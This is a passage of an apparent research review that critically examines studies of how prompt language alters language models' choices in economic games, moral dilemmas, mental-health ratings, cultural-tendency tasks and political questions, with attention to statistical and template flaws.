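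The paper suggests four causes and tests none of them fully. The story and persona stay the same while the numbers change, so the weight of the numbers relative to the story and persona may change too. Models may also represent decimals differently from whole numbers, follow instructions differently because of their training, or have learned from human text that bigger numbers matter more. Writing Gemini's penalties with three decimal places instead of two moved cooperation by about one point, while raising λ from 0.1 to 1 moved it by ten points. This is evidence against the number of decimal places as the cause, at least in Gemini.

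The persona is ambiguous. Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when the prompt called it cooperative and 80% when the prompt called it selfish. The paper's most likely explanation is that a suspect under interrogation can cooperate with either a partner or the police.

### Sensitivity to scale in each language

The table shows the range of cooperation over the ten scales, in percentage points, for each language separately.

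| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.6 | 31.4 | 13.0 | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44.9 | 22.6 | 28.9 | 41.4 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 41.2 | 31.7 | 31.4 | 16.2 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 15.5 | 8.3 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 85.5 | 53.6 | 74.0 | 38.1 | 78.6 |

English was the most sensitive language for every model except Claude. Each range is taken across ten averages of 40 games. Random error alone could produce a range of around ten points, so little can be concluded from Qwen's figures, but the larger contrasts are well beyond noise. The study also found that the effect of scale differs by language in every model, with p-values below 10⁻⁴⁷. The exact p-values deserve little weight because the test estimates dozens of terms from only 200 blocks of games per model.

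The language effect can reverse when the scale changes. At λ = 0.01, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 75% of the time in French and 45% in English. At λ = 1, it cooperated 55% of the time in French and 86% in English. An experimenter who used only one of these scales would have reported that cooperation was either 30 points higher or 31 points lower in French than in English.

No language made the models more cooperative in general. In the paper's analysis of variance, language alone accounts for 1.5% of the variation between conditions, and combinations of model and language account for 17.0%. The paper reports the 1.5% as highly significant, but tests it against the variation left over within these five models. A claim about language models in general should instead be tested against how much the effect of language varies from model to model. On that test, the shared effect of language is smaller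 than chance would usually produce (F = 0.36), and the shared effect of scale is not significant either (F = 1.3).

### A reversed goal and a rule for unreadable answers

The Arabic and Chinese templates list penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward. A player who treats the numbers as rewards gets 10 instead of 6 by "cooperating" with a defector, and 2 instead of 0 by "cooperating" with a cooperator, so the selfish choice is the one that the study counts as cooperation. A high rate of cooperation in Chinese could therefore mean that the model was generous, or that it was selfish and followed the instruction to maximise its reward. Huynh and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe this matrix, because they rank the numbers as if they were rewards but still call the first option defection.

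The study copied the templates byte for byte from Buscemi and colleagues' published files, so their Arabic and Chinese results probably have the same fault, even though native speakers had edited the translations. The later study found the fault but kept it to stay comparable, and it treats the five versions as five different stimuli. That is fair when comparing scales within one language, though the faulty goal might matter more at some scales than at others. Across languages, only English, French and Vietnamese can be compared with much confidence. Rerunning the Arabic and Chinese games with a corrected goal would cost about $50 at the prices the paper lists.

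When the software could not read a reply, it asked again up to twice and then recorded a defection. This rule can only lower measured cooperation, as the paper argues, but it can also create a difference between scales, which the paper denies, because unreadable replies may be more common at some scales, or in some languages, than in others. Each collection run had a limit of 2% unreadable replies, but if a run covered all five languages and all its failures occurred in one of them, that language's measured cooperation rate could fall by up to ten percentage points. This did not happen with Gemini, whose logs show that none of its 40,000 decisions needed a second attempt. For the other models, the released data don't show how many replies failed in each language, so nobody can calculate bounds for each language's missing answers.

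### Which results agree

GPT models cooperated less in Vietnamese than in English in two games. One was the public goods game, played by GPT-4o. The other was the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rate over the ten scales averaged about 57% in Vietnamese and 80% in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated less in Vietnamese, but Gemini and Grok cooperated more. GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated less when the penalties were small numbers. In a smaller scaling test by Huynh and colleagues, GPT-4o also cooperated less when the penalties were small numbers, while Mistral Large cooperated more.

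Models were often more guarded outside English, though the pattern varied by model and task. They usually demanded more money to wait and rejected more ultimatum offers, and GPT-4o avoided risk more in Chinese. But o1-mini took more risk in Chinese when it played Hong Kong respondents, and buyers and sellers reached agreement slightly more often in the Indian languages than in English. The effect of language can differ between tasks even for the same model and pair of languages. For example, switching GPT-4o from English to Chinese left its price for an hour's wait about the same but more than doubled its estimated risk aversion for Nanjing respondents.

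## Moral, political and cultural choices

Researchers have tested moral choices in far more languages than choices about money, partly because a large set of human answers already exists. In an online experiment called the Moral Machine, people from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions for a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Each decision was about which of two individuals or groups to spare, such as a boy or an elderly man. Two 2024 studies gave language models problems like these.

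### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote 460 problems in English and used Google Translate to cover 107 languages. They listed the two groups in both orders, which made 98,440 prompts, and ran 19 models at temperature 0. To discourage refusals, they wrote the start of the answer themselves ("it should save") and let the model continue. For each language they calculated six choice shares, such as how often a model spares the young over the elderly, or more lives over fewer. They then measured the distance from people's shares:

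misalignment = √[Σ (p_model − p_people)²]

The sum covers the six shares, so a perfect match scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.45.

Misalignment was about the same in widely spoken and less spoken languages. For Llama 3.1 70B, the model whose choices were closest to people's, it averaged 0.54 over the five most spoken languages and 0.53 over six less spoken ones listed in the paper. Luxembourgish had the lowest misalignment of the eleven, at 0.37. In most other models, too, misalignment did not correlate significantly with the number of speakers. Jin and colleagues conclude that low-resource languages are at no disadvantage on these problems, but the number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's resource level.

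A model can agree equally well with people in two languages and still choose differently in them. Suppose people spare the young 70% of the time, and a model does so 50% of the time in one language and 90% in another. The model is 20 points from people in both languages, but its two shares are 40 points apart. With six shares, there are many more ways to be equally far from the human answers. If a model's misalignment with the same human answers is 0.54 in each of two languages, its choices in those languages can be up to 1.08 apart. The human answers also differ by country, so a model that chose identically in two languages could still agree better with the speakers of one of them.

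The models' choices differed between languages. In most languages, Llama 3.1 70B always spared people over animals, but it did not always do so in a group that includes Georgian and Filipino. In another group, which includes Hungarian and Kazakh, it had almost no preference for fit people over unfit ones. Jin and colleagues summarise the variation across languages as a standard deviation, which ranges from 14.7 to 24.7 depending on the model. If this combines all six shares, as the formula suggests, the typical spread is 6 to 10 percentage points per share. Some of that spread is noise from the limited number of problems and the use of only one translation per language.

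Poor comprehension can make a model's choices look closer to people's. If people spare the young 70% of the time and a model always does, the gap is 30 points. If the model guesses at random on 40% of its answers in a language it knows less well, it spares the young 80% of the time and the gap shrinks to 10 points. This could easily happen here, because GPT-4o mini, the model furthest from people, also had the most extreme preferences. Similar scores in large and small languages are therefore weak evidence that the models understood the problems equally well.

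The second study, *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024), used better translations but had more trouble with missing answers. It took the scenarios in ten languages from the Moral Machine website, and native speakers translated the instructions. The study found that preferences varied across languages within the same model and often differed from people's. Llama 3, for example, tended to save fewer people rather than more. The models answered 13 problems per conversation, and if any answer was invalid, the researchers repeated the whole conversation. They had to repeat 1% of English conversations and 38% of Arabic ones. If failures were independent, only about 3.6% of individual Arabic answers were invalid. But the repeats still removed far more failures in Arabic than in English.

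### Moral judgments collected in each language

Translated dilemmas may carry the assumptions of the culture that produced them. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined translated problems with ones written and judged by native speakers. It tested 13 open models (2 to 70 billion parameters) in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. A machine translation model translated three sets of problems, two from English and one from Chinese, into the other languages. The native speakers' problems came from a fourth set, UniMoral, which has 194 per language.

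The study scores models by weighted F1, which measures how well their verdicts match people's. A perfect match scores 1, and a coin toss scores about 0.5. On the native problems, the average was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Farid and colleagues argue that these results rule out translation as the main reason models score higher in English.

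Using problems originally written in each language rules out translation errors in those problems, but it means the problems differ between languages. The English ones may be easier, or people may have agreed more about them. A fixed effect for each problem can't correct for this, because each problem exists in only one language.

The lowest scores probably don't measure moral judgment. If the correct verdicts were evenly split, a model that gave the same verdict every time would score 0.33, about the Hindi average. The same model can also score very high on one set of problems and very low on another in the same language. In Hindi, Qwen3.5 27B scored 0.93 on problems about justice and 0.13 on problems about duties, and Gemma 4 26B scored 0.93 on everyday morality and 0.11 on exceptions to rules. A model that reads Hindi well enough to get the first score should not score far below chance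 on the second. Unreadable answers, reversed labels or a tendency to give one verdict are more likely causes. Some prompts also offered "uncertain" as an answer, which would lower the score of a model that chose it often.

The translated sets are more useful for measuring a language effect, since the problems are the same in every language. On the sets translated from English, the models' verdicts in English differed from those in Spanish on 18% of problems, in Russian on 20% and in Chinese on 21%. On the set translated from Chinese, the Chinese and English verdicts differed on 18%. The study didn't test rewording within a single language, but Jin and colleagues did. They gave two Llama 3 models five paraphrases of their trolley problems in 14 languages, and two paraphrases in the same language led to different choices about 19% of the time. The comparison is loose because the models and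 problems were different, but it suggests that changes of wording could account for much of the disagreement between the closest languages.

Farid and colleagues also asked whether the models adopt the values of a language's speakers. The people who judged the native problems had filled in a questionnaire on moral values. Their concern for care, which includes avoiding harm, did not significantly predict the models' choices in any of the six languages, and the few links with other values had no common pattern. With only 194 problems per language, the study could have missed weak links. The models' explanations were more alike than their verdicts. The study classified one model's explanations by type of moral reasoning, and reasoning about consequences dominated in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties did. The evidence that language changes a model's verdicts is therefore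 stronger than the evidence that it moves them towards local morals.

### Stigma and depression in English and Chinese

Surveys have found more stigma around mental illness in Chinese and other East Asian societies than in Western ones, so a model that absorbs attitudes from text might show more of it in Chinese. Xu and Hu (2026) tested this in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, both well behind today's best models, questionnaires that yield seven stigma scores. GPT-4o scored higher in Chinese on all seven, while Qwen3-32B scored higher on six and the same on the seventh.

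The study's significance tests exaggerate the precision of these differences. The study asked every question 100 times per language at temperature 0, and the tests appear to count each repeat as an independent observation. On a questionnaire with 28 statements, GPT-4o averaged 4.44 in Chinese and 4.39 in English, and the study reports this gap of 0.05 as significant. If each statement counts as one observation instead, the standard error is about 0.23, more than four times the gap. Pairing the Chinese and English answers to each statement could reduce this error, but the published figures don't allow that calculation. The largest gap is more convincing. It appears on a scale about the shame of seeking help, where GPT-4o scored 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English.

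Xu and Hu also gave the models two practical tasks, and here they compared the languages item by item. In the first, the models had to detect stigmatising remarks in conversations with a chatbot. GPT-4o found 47% of them in English and 43% in Chinese, and Qwen3 found 55% and 44%. False alarms were about equally rare. In the second, the models rated the severity of depression in social media posts on four levels. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3 the figures were 46 and 17.

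The Chinese ratings were milder but only slightly less accurate, with accuracy falling by 1.3 points for GPT-4o and 3.0 points for Qwen3. Both models tended to rate mild posts too severely, but less so in Chinese. A second translation gave results in the same direction, though the size of the effects varied. Milder ratings could still cause a screening tool to miss someone's severe depression.

Xu and Hu suggest that such differences may reflect attitudes in the societies where people speak each language, but another experiment gives a reason to doubt this. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* separately varied the language of a message and the country where the person it described lived. ChatGPT-4o rated the person's depression at 68.2 for English messages and 66.7 for Chinese ones, but it rated people living in China higher (68.6) than those in the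 United States (66.3). If a Chinese message lowered the rating by making the model assume a Chinese setting, stating that setting should have lowered it too. Language had a larger effect on advice. The model's likelihood of recommending a therapist was 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese, and the country made no significant difference.

### More collectivist in Chinese?

*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT is more interdependent and holistic when used in Chinese than in English, and that the Chinese model ERNIE shows the same pattern. Psychologists have long used these terms to compare East Asian and Western thinking. An interdependent person gives weight to the group and its harmony, while an independent person gives weight to personal goals. Holistic thinking explains events by their context, while analytic thinking relies on formal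 logic and the traits of individual people or objects.

*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that ran seven tasks 100 times each per language. In one task, the models chose between pairs of circles to represent a person's relationship with family or colleagues. In Chinese, they chose pairs that overlapped more. They also explained people's behaviour more by circumstances and less by personality when using Chinese. They were more likely to reject a valid argument with an absurd conclusion, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants, and they gave higher odds that two fighting kindergarteners would become lovers as adults.

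The difference extended to advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* reports that, for an insurance company's slogan, GPT tended to recommend "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and "Your family's future, your promise" in Chinese. Telling the model in English that it was an average person born and living in China moved its answers towards those it gave in Chinese, so an assumed identity can produce a similar pattern without a change of language.

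Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute these conclusions. They point out that each task had only about 4 to 12 items, and that Lu and colleagues tested only two models and did not publish the items or prompts. The small number of items is the most serious of these problems. Sun and Wang report that the study used temperature 0, so a hundred runs of the same four questions come close to being only four observations. The runs can show that the models answered those four questions differently in Chinese, but not how they would answer other questions.

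The same issue affects the effect sizes, which Lu and Zhang describe as medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. Those standards are meant for gaps measured against the variation between people. If the calculation used the variation between nearly identical runs of the model instead, even a trivial gap would look large.

Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of four tasks and gave them to eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Ernie 4.5. The table shows the average difference across the eight models and every significant difference for an individual model.

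| Task | Scale | Average, Chinese minus English | Significant for single models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the situation improve? | 0 to 1 | +0.005 | DeepSeek +0.025, Qwen +0.015 |
| Causes of a person's behaviour | 1 to 7 | +0.023 | Qwen +0.567, GPT −0.183, Ernie −0.175 |
| Is the argument acceptable? | yes or no | 0.000 | None |
| How will a relationship develop? | 1 to 7 | −0.004 | Kimi −0.30, GPT +0.23 |

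Sun and Wang conclude that the prompt language has minimal effect. They base this mainly on the lack of significant differences, which alone can't establish it, and they did not run equivalence tests. But their p-values can be used for a rough equivalence test. The 90% interval for the average difference runs from about −0.1 to +1.1 percentage points for the first task, and from −0.07 to +0.06 on a seven-point scale for the last. So on these items, the eight models taken together answered almost the same in both languages.

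Some individual models did respond differently depending on the language. In the three tasks with ratings, seven of the 24 tests of single models were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. Qwen's half-point difference on the causes of behaviour is far too large to be chance, but it nearly disappears when averaged with the results of seven other models. The effects also have no common direction. GPT's rating was lower in Chinese on one task and higher on another, which counts against a stable cultural tendency in that model.

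### Could the new tasks have found the effect?

The task on the causes of behaviour was a poor test of the claim. Sun and Wang told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had already found that a similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so their account predicts little difference between the languages here. The published template also included an instruction not to assume anything about cultural background.

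The scoring may also have hidden an effect. Each of the 30 scenarios came with four statements, which the paper describes as covering both personality and circumstances. The p-values match a test that pools all 120 ratings. If a model answering in Chinese agreed more with the statements about circumstances and less with those about personality, the two changes would cancel out in the pooled average. The test should have compared the two kinds of statement.

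Sun and Wang present the first task as a replication of the questionnaires on group loyalty, but it measures something different. The questionnaires test agreement with statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", while the task's sample item is about how likely two people in conflict are to get on better over time. A model could give the same answer to that item in both languages and still value the group more in Chinese.

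The arguments task has too few items for the test applied to it. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini gave the same answer in both languages on 87% to 93% of the 30 arguments. That is good evidence of consistency, but it means at most four answers changed for each model. Even if all four had changed in the direction that Lu and colleagues predict, the p-value could not have been below 0.125.

Sun and Wang also required a justification for every answer, to encourage more deliberate responses. But their template puts the score before the justification, so the justification can't have changed the score for a model that answers without reasoning first. Their instruction to choose the neutral rating when a scenario lacked detail probably matters more, because it would pull uncertain answers to the middle of the scale in both languages.

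The two studies also used different versions of the models. Lu and colleagues tested a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and ERNIE 3.5. The picture task comes closest to a direct repeat because it reused one of the original images. Among the newer models, which included GPT-4.1, only Ernie answered differently in the two languages. Four pictures are too few to prove much, but the result is consistent with the effect having weakened in GPT since 2023. Testing both versions of GPT on both sets of items would show whether the models or the items explain the disagreement.

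When a task has few items, the wording of a single one can affect the results. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compared how models rate humans and AIs on qualities such as creativity. Ratings of productivity and emotional perceptiveness differed between humans and AIs in English but not in Chinese. A back-translation check had flagged the Chinese terms for exactly these two qualities, because the first suggests efficiency and the second suggests consideration for others. Wording can't explain every difference between the languages, since ratings of intrinsic worth also differed and the check found no problem with that term.

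Both sides claim more than the evidence supports. GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 probably did answer the original questions differently in Chinese, in the direction cultural psychology predicts. Nobody has shown that this extends to most questions about the group and the self, or to most models. Sun and Wang's results make a large general shift in newer models unlikely for the judgments they tested, but their study hardly tests the claim about group loyalty.

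### Few political differences or many?

Studies of politics disagree in a similar way. Weeber and colleagues (2026) found very few significant differences across five Western European languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found thirteen reliable shifts out of thirty among English, Spanish and French. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes a study in which the same model often showed different political leanings in Chinese and English. Xu and Hu cite a study of territorial disputes by Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2024), in which models' answers followed the political position associated with the language.

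The choice of languages and topics probably explains part of this. In a territorial dispute, speakers of the two languages often support opposite sides, and the texts a model learns from are likely to differ in the same way. Dutch and German speakers, for example, aren't divided like this over taxes. But closely related languages don't guarantee agreement, because Levy Yeyati and colleagues found differences between Western European languages.

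The models matter at least as much. On the same questions about the Swiss votes, GPT-5.4 almost always gave the same answer in all four languages, while Mistral's model did so only half the time, partly because of refusals. A study of GPT-5.4 alone would have reported almost no language effect, while a study of Mistral's model alone would have reported a very large one. In the Political Compass data, the largest shift came from the oldest model, GPT-3.5. But Gurgurov and colleagues found that more capable models don't always show fewer significant differences.

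The number of questions also affects how many differences a study reports. Suppose a change of language moves 10% of a model's answers, two to the left for every one to the right. With 30 statements, two answers move left and one moves right, too few for any test to detect a shift. With 600 statements, 40 move left and 20 move right, which is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01) even though the model's behaviour is the same.

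The most important difference between studies may be whether they average over topics. In the data of Amayuelas and colleagues, leans that changed with the topic mattered far more than a constant lean in each language. A study that combines many topics into one left–right score will mostly measure the constant lean and find little difference between languages. A study that examines single topics in the same models could find many differences, and both results would be correct.
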